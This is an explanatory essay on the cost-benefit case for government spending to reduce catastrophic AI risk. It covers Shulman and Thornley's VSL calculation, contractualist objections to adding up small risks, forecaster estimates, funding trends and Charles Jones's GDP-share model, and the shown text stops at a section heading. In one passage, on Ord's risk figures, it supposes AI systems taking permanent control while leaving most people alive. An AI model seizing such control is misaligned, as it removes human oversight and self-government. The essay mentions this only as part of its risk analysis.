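# The present-generation cost-benefit case for reducing AI risk, and the objection to adding up small risks

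## The argument and the objection in outline

The present-generation case for reducing AI risk is that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, including those that advanced AI might cause, because a small cut in everyone's risk of dying is worth more than it costs. Its defenders, mostly economists and philosophers, count only the benefits to people now alive. The main philosophical objection is that no number of small cuts in risk outweighs the claim of one person who will otherwise die.

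The first statement compares a benefit with its cost, and the second compares it with what someone else stands to lose, so the two do not contradict each other outright. They conflict when the money could have been spent on saving the person who will otherwise die, or when the cost falls so heavily on a few people that they have a serious complaint of their own. Much of the dispute is about how far spending on AI safety fits either case.

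### Why the defenders leave future generations out

The more familiar argument for spending heavily to prevent catastrophe comes from longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all the lives that would have followed. The argument relies mostly on those future lives, because there might be trillions of them.

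Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar practical conclusion with a different argument. They worry that a democratic government cannot act on the longtermist argument, because it depends on the premise that the non-existence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, and many people reject that premise. They are not hostile to longtermism themselves. They wrote the chapter for the collection *Essays on Longtermism*, and they recommend that longtermists use their argument in politics.

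Shulman and Thornley say it also "overshoots". If the loss is overwhelming, then almost any sacrifice now is worth making for a minuscule reduction in the chance of it. A government that believed this might, they write, pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that pose even very small risks, or build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilization. It would raise consumption taxes and cut pensions and medical care to fund these projects, and would lose the support of most of its citizens. Policies justified by cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, seldom require citizens to give up much more than is in their own interest, because the analysis measures benefits largely by what citizens would themselves pay.

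The point about overshooting is the weaker of the two as a criticism of longtermism in general. Someone can believe that future people matter as much as present ones and still think there are limits to what a state may force on people now, just as someone can care equally about foreigners without wanting to impoverish their own country to help them. Shulman and Thornley concede that not all longtermists accept the claims that lead to the extreme result. But a longtermist who adds such limits still has to tell the finance ministry how much risk a billion dollars must remove to be well spent, and cost-benefit analysis provides that figure.

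Two earlier works took a similar approach, but neither made a present-generation case in the strict sense, because both counted future lives. Richard Posner, an American appeals judge, applied cost-benefit analysis to extinction-scale risks in *Catastrophe* (2004). He doubled the death toll of a giant asteroid strike to allow for future lives not lived, according to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book. *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing extinction-level asteroid impacts, and based the value of preventing them on all future human lives.

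The strict version has since reached politicians. In May 2026 the Australian minister Andrew Leigh argued in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), that standard valuation methods already support large spending even with zero weight on the unborn, although he does think future lives matter. He drew on the economist Charles Jones, who wrote *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025).

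### Cost-benefit analysis and the value of a statistical life

A policy passes a cost-benefit test when its total benefits, expressed in money, exceed its total costs. A presidential order requires US federal agencies to carry out such an analysis for any regulation with an economic impact of $100 million or more, according to *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guidance page of the US Environmental Protection Agency. Agencies have mostly not applied the method to catastrophes. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, attributes this more to procedure than to any defect in the method. Seen this way, the defenders' proposal is rather conservative, since they want governments to apply a method they already use to a risk they have neglected.

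The awkward part is expressing a lower risk of death in money. Economists do it through willingness to pay, the most that a person would give up to get the benefit. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year from some hazard, and each would pay $1,000 to be rid of it. Removing the hazard prevents one death on average, and together the 10,000 people would pay $10 million for that. The $10 million is the value of a statistical life, or VSL. The same figure comes from dividing one person's payment by the size of the cut in risk:

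VSL = $1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million.

These numbers are realistic. The economist Kip Viscusi used them to explain the idea to Marketplace (2019), an American business news programme. In his version, the 10,000 people were workers who earned about $1,000 extra a year for accepting the risk. Nobody in the example has put a price on a life. The EPA stresses that the figure does not estimate what any person or group would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular individual.

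Suppose that removing the hazard costs $6 million. The benefit is $10 million, so the policy passes the cost-benefit test. If the 10,000 people split the bill equally, each pays $600 for something worth $1,000 to them, and it is hard to see who could object. But the test does not require an equal split. If thirty households pay the whole $6 million, at $200,000 each, the totals are the same and the policy still passes.

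According to the EPA, a policy passes if the people who gain could in principle compensate the people who lose and leave everyone better off. Economists call this the potential compensation test, or the Kaldor-Hicks test, and it doesn't require that any compensation actually be paid. The agency adds that the test leaves out how benefits and costs fall on different people, and that officials will usually need other information. A critic of aggregation would agree, but would consider the omission more serious than the agency's wording suggests.

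The case for spending to prevent catastrophe has the same structure with larger numbers. Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year programme that would cost less than $400 billion and reduce the risk of an event that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. They use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to convert that reduction into dollars and compare it with the cost.

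### Contractualism and the case against adding up

The objection comes mainly from contractualism, the moral theory that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this theory, an act is wrong when any principle that would permit it is one that someone could reasonably reject. Many moral theorists would agree that wrong acts are the ones we cannot justify to others. A utilitarian, for example, can say that we cannot justify them because they fail to produce the most good. Scanlon holds instead that acts are wrong because we cannot justify them to others.

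Much then depends on what counts as a reasonable rejection. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, an essay from Rethink Priorities, a research organization that studies how to direct charitable money, identifies two constraints. First, people may object to a principle only for personal reasons, which concern their own well-being, claims or status, so five people cannot combine their objections into one larger objection. Second, objections must be compared. I cannot reasonably reject a principle just because it would burden me, since every alternative may burden someone else more.

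Scanlon's best-known illustration is the Transmitter Room. In the essay's retelling, a technician at a television station has touched exposed wires during the World Cup final and is receiving very painful electric shocks. He cannot free himself, but you can save him by switching off the equipment, which would interrupt the worldwide broadcast for ten minutes. Scanlon thinks you must switch it off, however many people are watching, and most readers agree.

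The theory yields that verdict by considering people one at a time. A viewer can object that a principle requiring the rescue would make her miss ten minutes of football. The technician can object that a principle permitting you to leave him there would let the shocks continue. His objection is far stronger than any individual viewer's, and the theory doesn't add the viewers' objections together, so it makes no difference whether there are a thousand viewers or a billion.

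A cost-benefit analyst does add them together. If each of a billion viewers would pay one cent to keep the picture, the broadcast is worth $10 million, the same as the value of a statistical life used above. With a large enough audience, cost-benefit analysis would favour leaving the technician where he is even if the shocks would kill him.

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, sets out the two reasons philosophers usually give against adding up small benefits and harms across people. One is the separateness of persons, associated with John Rawls and Robert Nozick. No one experiences the sum of a billion small disappointments, so treating that sum as a single huge complaint invents a person who suffers it. The other is respect for the person with most at stake, which Frances Kamm has argued for. Weighing missed football against a man's agony fails to take seriously what is happening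 to him. Neither reason commits the critic to a view about which outcome is better. Curran allows that choosing the small benefits might produce more good overall and could still be wrong.

The separateness of persons, taken strictly, rules out more aggregation than most of its proponents want to reject. No one experiences the sum of ten people's paralysis, yet to many of these proponents it seems right to save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one from death. Anti-aggregative views therefore come in a full and a partial form.

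Full anti-aggregation forbids adding complaints together at all. The decision-maker compares individual complaints in pairs and acts so as to make the strongest remaining complaint as weak as possible. Numbers can still break ties between equal claims. Scanlon argues that if you can save either one stranger or two others from death, you should save the two, because otherwise the second of the two could complain that you had acted as though she were not there. He insists that this involves no summing.

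Partial aggregation permits adding up smaller claims when each is strong enough, compared with the rival claim, to be relevant to it. As Francis (2024) explains in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, a large number of somewhat less serious harms can outweigh a serious harm, but no number of trivial harms can. For example, enough cases of paraplegia outweigh a death, but no number of paper cuts does. Defenders of the view disagree about where relevance stops, but this hardly matters for examples like these.

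Risks are harder to classify. A 1-in-10,000 chance of death could count as a serious harm, like paraplegia, because death is as serious as any harm, or as a minor one, like a paper cut, because the chance is so small.

### Judging before and after the outcome

The answer depends on when one assesses people's complaints. Judging a policy ex ante means considering each person's prospects before the outcome is known, while judging it ex post means considering the complaints people would have in the outcomes the policy may produce.

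In a hypothetical case, a million people each face a separate 1-in-10,000 risk of death from a contaminated medicine. A health service can spend the same money either on removing the contamination or on an operation for one patient who will certainly die without it. Ex ante, the operation would save the patient's life, while removing the contamination would reduce each of the other people's risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Her claim is therefore about 10,000 times as strong as any of theirs. Pairwise comparison favours her, and so does partial aggregation if risks that small are irrelevant beside near-certain death.

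Assessed ex post, the same facts support the opposite conclusion. About a hundred of the million will die if the contamination stays. Nobody can name them yet, but each will lose exactly what the patient would lose. That makes roughly a hundred complaints of death against one, so both Scanlon's tie-breaker and partial aggregation now favour cleaning up the medicine.

The comparison with the Transmitter Room is also questionable here, because enough small risks of death result in deaths, while lost minutes of football never add up to an electric shock for anyone.

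Contractualists disagree about whether to adopt the ex ante or the ex post standpoint. Rethink Priorities favours the ex ante version, partly because it explains why a mass vaccination programme can be permissible even though a few recipients will foreseeably suffer serious harm. The ex post version has trouble satisfying the ex ante Pareto principle, which requires us to choose an option if it gives every person better prospects than any alternative. Suikkanen wants to count both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live under. Francis rejects the most popular versions of both views, and argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk to a very large number of people even when a few others face certain harm. There are therefore at least four anti-aggregative views of catastrophe spending, since each standpoint can be combined with the full or the partial form, and some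 philosophers hold none of them.

An AI catastrophe also differs from the contaminated medicine, which posed a million separate risks, so that some deaths were practically certain. In a global catastrophe, everyone's risk depends on the same event, and the most likely result of doing nothing is that no one dies from it. Curran therefore thinks that even an ex post view gives little support to spending to reduce the risk.

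Both of these critics were arguing against longtermism. Rethink Priorities concludes that the claims of the world's poorest people, whom a donor can help greatly and with high confidence, take priority over the claims of those whom work on extinction risk might benefit. Its argument relies heavily on the weakness of future people's claims. Curran explicitly sets aside any prudential reasons we have for reducing such risks. That is a large exemption here, because the present-generation case rests on people's prudential interest in their own survival. Still, one of her central examples compares ten dying patients with a whole country whose citizens face a tiny risk of an AI disaster within their own lifetimes. The example does not depend on anyone being unborn, so the objection could also apply to the present-generation case.

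Whether the objection applies depends on which steps of the calculation, if any, add up claims across people in the way the critics forbid. A person who decides that $1,000 is a fair price for a safer year is weighing her own money against her own risk, and contractualists don't object to that. The analyst then multiplies that amount by the population, compares the total with a cost that may fall on other people, and treats the result as a reason to fund this programme ahead of whatever else the money could buy.

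## How the government cost-benefit calculation works

Shulman and Thornley estimate how likely a global catastrophe is, estimate the cost of a programme that would make one less likely, and convert the reduction in risk into dollars. The arithmetic is easy to check by hand. The main problem is the estimate of how much risk the programme removes, which affects the result more than any other input and has the least evidence behind it.

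### An American's risk of dying in a catastrophe

No event has ever killed 5 billion people, so nobody can estimate the risk from past frequencies. Shulman and Thornley mainly use published estimates, and their calculation uses those of the philosopher Toby Ord. For the next hundred years, Ord puts the risk from AI at 10%, from engineered pandemics (caused by pathogens modified in a laboratory) at 3%, and from full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves about a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe.

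A risk of 1.85% per decade, repeated for ten decades, produces the same 17%. A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people out of a world population of less than 9 billion, so a person at average risk would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in one. Multiplying 5/9 by 1.85% gives 1.03%. Some Americans will die of other causes first, which brings the figure down to about 1% for the coming decade. Shulman and Thornley point out that this is about ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident.

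These inputs do not all measure the same thing. Ord's figures for AI and pandemics are for existential catastrophes, meaning ones that destroy humanity's long-term potential. A pandemic could kill 5 billion people and still leave survivors who eventually recover, so 3% is probably too low for this purpose, as Shulman and Thornley note. The AI figure could also be too high, because AI systems might take permanent control and leave most people alive. That would be an existential catastrophe with few deaths, and a calculation based on the value of a statistical life would assign almost no value to preventing it. Shulman and Thornley nonetheless use the 10% unadjusted. They also treat every full-scale nuclear war as a global catastrophe, although Shulman expects fewer famine deaths than the 5.5 billion in the estimate they cite.

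Ord got his 10% for AI by multiplying two guesses, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. The first now looks low, and raising it to 90% would bring the total to 18%. The second is much harder to check, but the other estimates of AI risk that Shulman and Thornley report are not far from Ord's 10%. Joseph Carlsmith, another philosopher, put the existential risk from AI at more than 10% before 2070. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer was 5% for human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment.

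An error in these numbers matters less than one might expect, because the valuation does not use the 17% figure. That figure only helps make the assumed reduction in risk plausible.

### What the programme contains

The $400 billion is rounded up from $319.6 billion, the ten-year cost of the items that Shulman and Thornley list. Most of the money would go toward reducing biological threats. Funding pandemic preparedness for a decade at the rate of the Biden administration's 2023 request would cost $176.4 billion. A Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor waterways and wastewater for signs of new pathogens, would cost $122.4 billion, and a larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention would add $0.8 billion. Measures against nuclear war would cost at most about $10 billion, and Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance.

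The AI money would fund research on making very powerful systems do what people intend and on how neural networks work internally, as well as the design of norms, policies and institutions. It is about 3% of the itemised total, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk on Ord's figures.

Shulman and Thornley have another argument for the pandemic measures that doesn't depend on forecasts of anything unprecedented. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. On that estimate, reducing the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. So about 94% of the programme could pass a cost-benefit test even if a global catastrophe were impossible. This argument doesn't support the AI part of the programme, because there has been no AI disaster of that size on which to base a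 similar calculation.

### From a cut in risk to a sum of money

Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole programme lowers the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. The valuation then runs as follows:

- 5/9 × 0.1 points = about 0.055 points off each American's risk of death;
- 0.055 points × 330 million people = 181,500 expected lives;
- 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion;
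- $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion.

In its second line, the calculation moves from one person's prospects to adding up benefits across people. The 181,500 lives are an average over possible futures, and the programme does not save that number from a global catastrophe in any of them. In nearly all futures it saves nobody from a catastrophe, either because none would have happened or because the programme fails to stop it. In about one in a thousand, it saves at least 180 million Americans.

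The dollar figures are deliberately cautious. Seven million dollars is the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation used for 2021. The last line discounts the benefit (reduces its value because it comes later) at 7% a year, the highest rate that the White House's regulatory office told agencies to use. Shulman and Thornley also assume that the government pays the full cost on the first day and the benefit arrives only at the end of the tenth year. They leave out foreigners' lives and any catastrophe with fewer than 5 billion deaths.

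The $646 billion still includes the benefit to children born during the decade. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people who were already alive in 2025, which leaves $517 billion. They valued the benefit by counting lives but use life-years here, which is more cautious because the youngest children have the most years to lose. The benefit to the present generation still exceeds the $400 billion cost, by a ratio of 1.3.

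That margin is thin, and a different way of valuing survival removes it. Health economists often count quality-adjusted life-years, each equal to one year in full health. At $100,000 per unit, Shulman and Thornley find that the 0.1-point cut is worth $412 billion, slightly more than its $400 billion cost. They don't calculate the 80% share of that figure, which is about $330 billion, enough to cover the itemised costs but not the full cost.

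Their best guesses are much more favourable. With a 0.5-point cut in risk, a value of $11.8 million per statistical life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is $8.05 trillion and the ratio is above 20. For Americans already alive, the ratio would be about 16. The larger cut in risk multiplies the benefit by five, the higher value of a life by about 1.7, and the lower discount rate by about 1.5. Economists can use data on wages and interest rates to debate the value of a life and the discount rate, but there are no comparable data for the cut in risk.

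### One world in a thousand

Shulman and Thornley say that they lack the space to defend the 0.1-percentage-point figure fully. They instead imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours in 2025, which differ in whatever we are uncertain about. If our evidence gives a 55% chance that the next president will be a Democrat, then that happens in 55% of the worlds. They claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in every thousand worlds, which they call "a low bar".

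A one-in-a-thousand reduction in risk sounds low partly because a thousand is a large number. But on the paper's estimates, only 18 or 19 of a thousand possible worlds have a catastrophe for the programme to prevent. The claim is therefore that a programme run by one government, and directed mostly at pandemics, would stop about one in 18 catastrophes. This is not absurd, but if the true risk is a tenth of the estimate, fewer than two of the thousand worlds have a catastrophe, and the programme would have to stop more than half of them to achieve the same reduction.

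Reaching the preferred figure of 0.5 points would require much more. Ord's estimates put the risk from engineered pandemics at about 0.3 points per decade. Even if the biological measures removed all of it, the nuclear and AI measures would have to contribute the other 0.2 points for $20 billion. Shulman and Thornley think Ord's pandemic estimate is too low, and if it is, the nuclear and AI measures would have to contribute less. But the programme would still have to remove more than a quarter of all the risk from the three sources.

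The thought experiment makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence, because the number of worlds in which the programme works is Shulman and Thornley's own probability written as a frequency. When they released the chapter as a working paper in 2024, Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a major funder of AI safety work. His role gives a finance ministry reason to seek a second opinion, but not to dismiss their judgement, since people close to a field may know best what money can do there.

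### The AI money on its own

The calculation treats the programme as one package, so it does not show whether the AI spending is worthwhile. The package could pass the cost-benefit test even if the AI research achieved nothing, and it could fail even if the AI research were an excellent investment.

Shulman and Thornley do not separate it out, but their figures make this simple to do. If a cut of 0.1 points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion buys its money's worth with a cut of

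0.1 × 10/646 = about 0.0015 percentage points.

If the calculation counts only Americans alive today, and so uses the $517 billion figure, the break-even cut in risk is about 0.0019 percentage points. At $100,000 per healthy year of life, it is about 0.003 points. The first figure means that the AI spending must prevent a global catastrophe in about two out of 100,000 imagined worlds. If Ord's 10% estimate is right and the risk is constant, about 1,050 of those worlds would otherwise have an AI catastrophe this decade.

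This target is much easier to meet than one in 18, so the case for AI safety research is stronger than the case for the package. Someone who thinks Shulman and Thornley exaggerate the effect of the spending by a factor of ten, or even fifty, could still accept the case for the research. The value of a life and the discount rate hardly matter here, because no official figure for either would change the break-even cut enough to alter the conclusion.

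However, a reduction this small can't be verified. No study could distinguish a drop of 0.002 percentage points in the probability of an unprecedented event from no change, or from a small increase. With a break-even figure this low, whether safety research helps on balance matters more than how much it helps. Suppose that the research prevents a catastrophe in 30 of the 100,000 worlds but causes one in 29 others by making powerful systems easier to build and sell. The net gain is one world, short of the two needed to break even, so the spending fails the test. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects of the nuclear measures, and experts could disagree about AI research in the same way.

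Formal models do not settle this either. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable systems. Moving computing power from customers to safety work early on reduces the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14% in one version of the model, and from 75% to 51% in another. The smaller reduction, 11 percentage points, is more than 5,000 times the break-even cut. But the model assumes how much safety work reduces risk, so the results show only what would follow if safety research were that effective. Gan also finds that if safety work advances capabilities, committing to it before the safety technology is known becomes more costly.

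### Current estimates of the risk from AI

How demanding the target is depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is, and forecasters disagree widely about that. The best recent source is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey conducted in May and June 2026 of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of prediction). Respondents estimated the probability, in each of two scenarios, that AI would cause more than 10% of the world's population to die within a five-year period.

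If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert puts the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, and by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one.

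Combining the two scenarios into one number would be useful, but it requires a probability for each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), an early report on the same panel, found that the average expert expected 23% of the panellists to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario had come closest to the truth. This figure is a forecast of how a vote will divide, so it can't be used as the probability of the rapid scenario. An expert who was 90% sure that progress would be slow could also answer 23% if she expected panellists to disagree about what they had seen.

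Informed people can disagree widely about the risk from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports estimates from 22 people who disagreed about the danger and worked through the question together. The concerned participants gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

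The table expresses these estimates as numbers of possible worlds. It spreads each risk evenly between the forecasters' dates and counts only benefits to Americans alive today. A catastrophe as the panel defines it kills at least a tenth of humanity, rather than at least five-ninths, so on the panel's figures the $10 billion must prevent more catastrophes to be worth spending.

| Estimate | AI catastrophes per 100,000 worlds over a decade | Number that $10 billion must prevent |
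|---|---|---|
| Ord, as used by Shulman and Thornley | about 1,050 | 2 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, rapid progress | about 2,100 | 11 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, slow progress | about 330 | 11 |
| Concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute collaboration | about 2,900 | 2 |
| Sceptical group in the same collaboration | about 16 | 2 |

On the figures in the first four rows, the spending has to remove at most about 3% of the risk from AI. On the sceptics' figure, it has to remove about an eighth. A sceptic could reasonably doubt that any research programme would do that. They could doubt even more that AI contributes noticeably to the 0.1 points for the package, since on their figure the whole risk from AI is less than 0.02 points. So the present-generation case for AI spending depends on how large the danger is, but it doesn't require a high estimate.

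There is not yet a good way to tell which forecasters to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large forecasting tournament on existential risk in 2022. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says that questions due to resolve by 2030 will help show whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views about long-run risk. Even then, skill at predicting fairly frequent events may be weak evidence of skill at predicting an event that has never happened.

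Some of the most alarming estimates of AI risk can't be used in this calculation. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continued. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. A million deaths is roughly one person in 8,000. Using the 10% in a formula where a catastrophe kills five people in nine would exaggerate the benefit several thousandfold.

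### If the danger comes early

Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that they spread the century's risk evenly over ten decades for convenience. When they wrote, the obvious worry was that this overstated the risk in the coming decade, since the critical period for AI might be more than ten years away. They thought better preparation in later decades would partly offset the overstatement.

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they mean the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. An estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, influenced them most. METR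 estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI itself.

The 23% from the Forecasting Research Institute panel suggests that many experts expected slower progress. The average expert thought that in 2030 most panellists would choose a scenario other than the rapid one. But the experts answered in 2025, well before METR's estimate appeared.

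Suppose the early forecast is right and all of Ord's 10% risk falls within the next ten years. Then 10,000 of the 100,000 worlds have an AI catastrophe, instead of 1,050, and preventing two of them looks even easier. The value of preventing an earlier catastrophe is also discounted less. At a 7% rate, it falls by about an eighth over two years, compared with almost half over ten. The risk reduction needed to justify spending $10 billion then drops to about 0.001 percentage points.

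But the same change makes the programme less effective. A government that spread the $10 billion evenly over the decade would have spent only $2 billion by then, and some of the research would be unfinished. The rest of the money would come too late to prevent that catastrophe. Lifland and colleagues therefore mainly want companies to pause or slow the development of the most advanced systems, followed by an international agreement, rather than more research funding. The $10 billion does not include the cost of such a policy.

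Even if powerful AI arrives early, the risk may not be concentrated in the next few years. In the expert panel's rapid scenario, where AI matches the best humans by 2030, the median forecasts imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about 0.1% a year after that. Ord's 10%, spread evenly, is also about 0.1% a year. On these figures, the constant-risk assumption understates the danger in the coming decade by a factor of two, which matters far less than a factor of ten would.

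### What more money would buy

Shulman and Thornley estimated that the world was spending less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at the time. The $10 billion they considered, spent at $1 billion a year, would have increased that spending at least tenfold, and they could plausibly say that governments had plenty of easy opportunities to choose from.

Philanthropists have since taken up some of them. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a rough digest of grant-makers, lists expected donations for 2026 that add up to about $1.8 billion, more than three times the total for 2025.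 That figure counts some money twice, because funders give to one another, and several entries are guesses. It also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research. Still, private donors alone now seem likely to give more in a year than Shulman and Thornley proposed the government spend.

Public spending has grown much less. Almeida (2026), in *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research*, reports that the US standards agency received $10 million for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the 2026 financial year, and $45 million for AI research that includes testing and evaluating models. The Defense Department's AI contracts were far larger, with a potential value of $90.7 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026). Potential value is the most that contracts could eventually pay out, not an annual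 budget.

The government's next billion dollars probably would not achieve as much as the first few hundred million. Shulman and Thornley expect steeply diminishing returns. In their pandemic example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. A measure that halves either chance removes half a percentage point of risk if the government adopts it alone, but only a quarter of a point if the other measure is already in place. They use this to argue that spending beyond what cost-benefit analysis recommends would add little safety. The same argument applies equally to public money that comes after $1.8 billion from philanthropists.

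There is also a shortage of people to spend the money. *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers*, a recruitment notice for Coefficient Giving, describes important gaps for which the funder has not received good applications. Its staff have therefore worked out what projects are missing and recruited people to lead them, which takes far more of their time per dollar than choosing among applications. Because the piece is meant to attract staff, it may overstate the shortage. But if its account is roughly accurate, a government that suddenly had $1 billion a year for AI safety would have to build the capacity to spend it well, and on the shorter forecasts it would have about a year to do so.

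## Charles Jones's estimate of how much national income to spend

Shulman and Thornley assess whether a particular list of programmes is worth its price. Jones instead asks how much of its income a society should give up to reduce the existential risk from AI, without specifying programmes. He gives his answer as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The share is at least 1% a year in most of the cases he considers and 15.8% in his central case. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion, as Gilson (2026) reports in an article for Stanford's business school, where Jones teaches. That is about 170 times the $1.8 billion in private donations to AI safety expected for 2026.

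The 15.8% figure seems to depend on a units error, explained below, so it isn't usable as it stands. The model is still worth understanding because it has only one person in it, so it puts a value on safety without weighing one person's claim against another's.

### From the pandemic to $100,000 a person

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans cut back their economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP. The disease killed about 0.3% of the population. Jones observes that many experts put the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade at 0.3% or higher, so spending a comparable share of GDP on AI safety could be worthwhile.

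Jones doesn't rely heavily on the comparison, and concedes that there is little reason to think the 4% was the right amount. An earlier paper he wrote with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow found that avoiding the pandemic entirely would have been worth 28% of GDP, assuming a death rate of 0.44%. Another difficulty is that the 0.3% is the death toll despite the precautions, whereas the case for precautions depends on how many deaths they prevent.

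His short calculation is more useful. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000, but the payment protects all of a person's remaining years, perhaps forty. Spread over two decades, the $100,000 comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year.

This assumes that the money removes the whole risk. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a talk at a Stanford reunion, Jones calls the calculation incomplete because it ignores how effective the spending is. The model is meant to account for that effectiveness.

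### The choice in the model

A single person has an income, y, and divides it between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. At the end of a period of T years, AI may kill the person, with a probability δ(x) that falls as x rises. If the person survives, the rest of life is worth V, which a factor β discounts because it comes later. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

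and u(c) is the well-being that consumption brings. At the best choice, the last dollar does as much good in one use as in the other:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

The left side is the well-being lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the cut in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. Jones rearranges this first-order condition into a more convenient form:

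s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, so the left side is safety spending relative to consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The risk is δ, and v is the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Ten million dollars is about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumed in 2023, so v is about 180.

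For a lower bound, Jones takes a risk of 1% and supposes that 1% more spending would reduce it by at least 0.01% of itself, from 1% to 0.9999%. Then

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

In a January 2025 draft, Jones called it "likely optimal" to spend at least 1.8% of GDP. By March he had softened this to "could be optimal". The change was sensible, since he offers the 0.01 figure as plausible but has no measurement to support it.

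### The baseline and the simulations

To find the best amount, and not just a lower bound, Jones has to specify how risk responds to any level of spending. He assumes that

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

The risk with no spending is δ₀, and φ is the fraction of it that spending can remove. N is the number of people who each spend x, and α determines how quickly spending reduces the risk. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and spending can remove half of it. Spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, lowering the total to 0.75%, and a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%.

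With these values and a ten-year period, the best share is 15.8% of GDP each year. The table gives Jones's results when he changes one input at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
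| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

More effective spending can lower the best share, as in the sixth row, because less money then does most of the job.

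Jones also drew 10 million random combinations of inputs. He let the initial risk range from 0 to 2%, the removable fraction from 0 to 100%, and the value of a statistical life from $5 million to $15 million, and he varied effectiveness and timing too. The best share of GDP to spend averages 8.1%. It is at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations, zero in 33.1%, and between the two in the remaining 1.8%.

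These percentages reflect the ranges Jones chose, so they don't mean there is a two-in-three chance that heavy spending is worthwhile. A government that is unsure of the inputs has to pick one budget that does well across all the possibilities. That budget may not be 8.1%, which is the average of the budgets that would be ideal in each.

### When the best amount is zero

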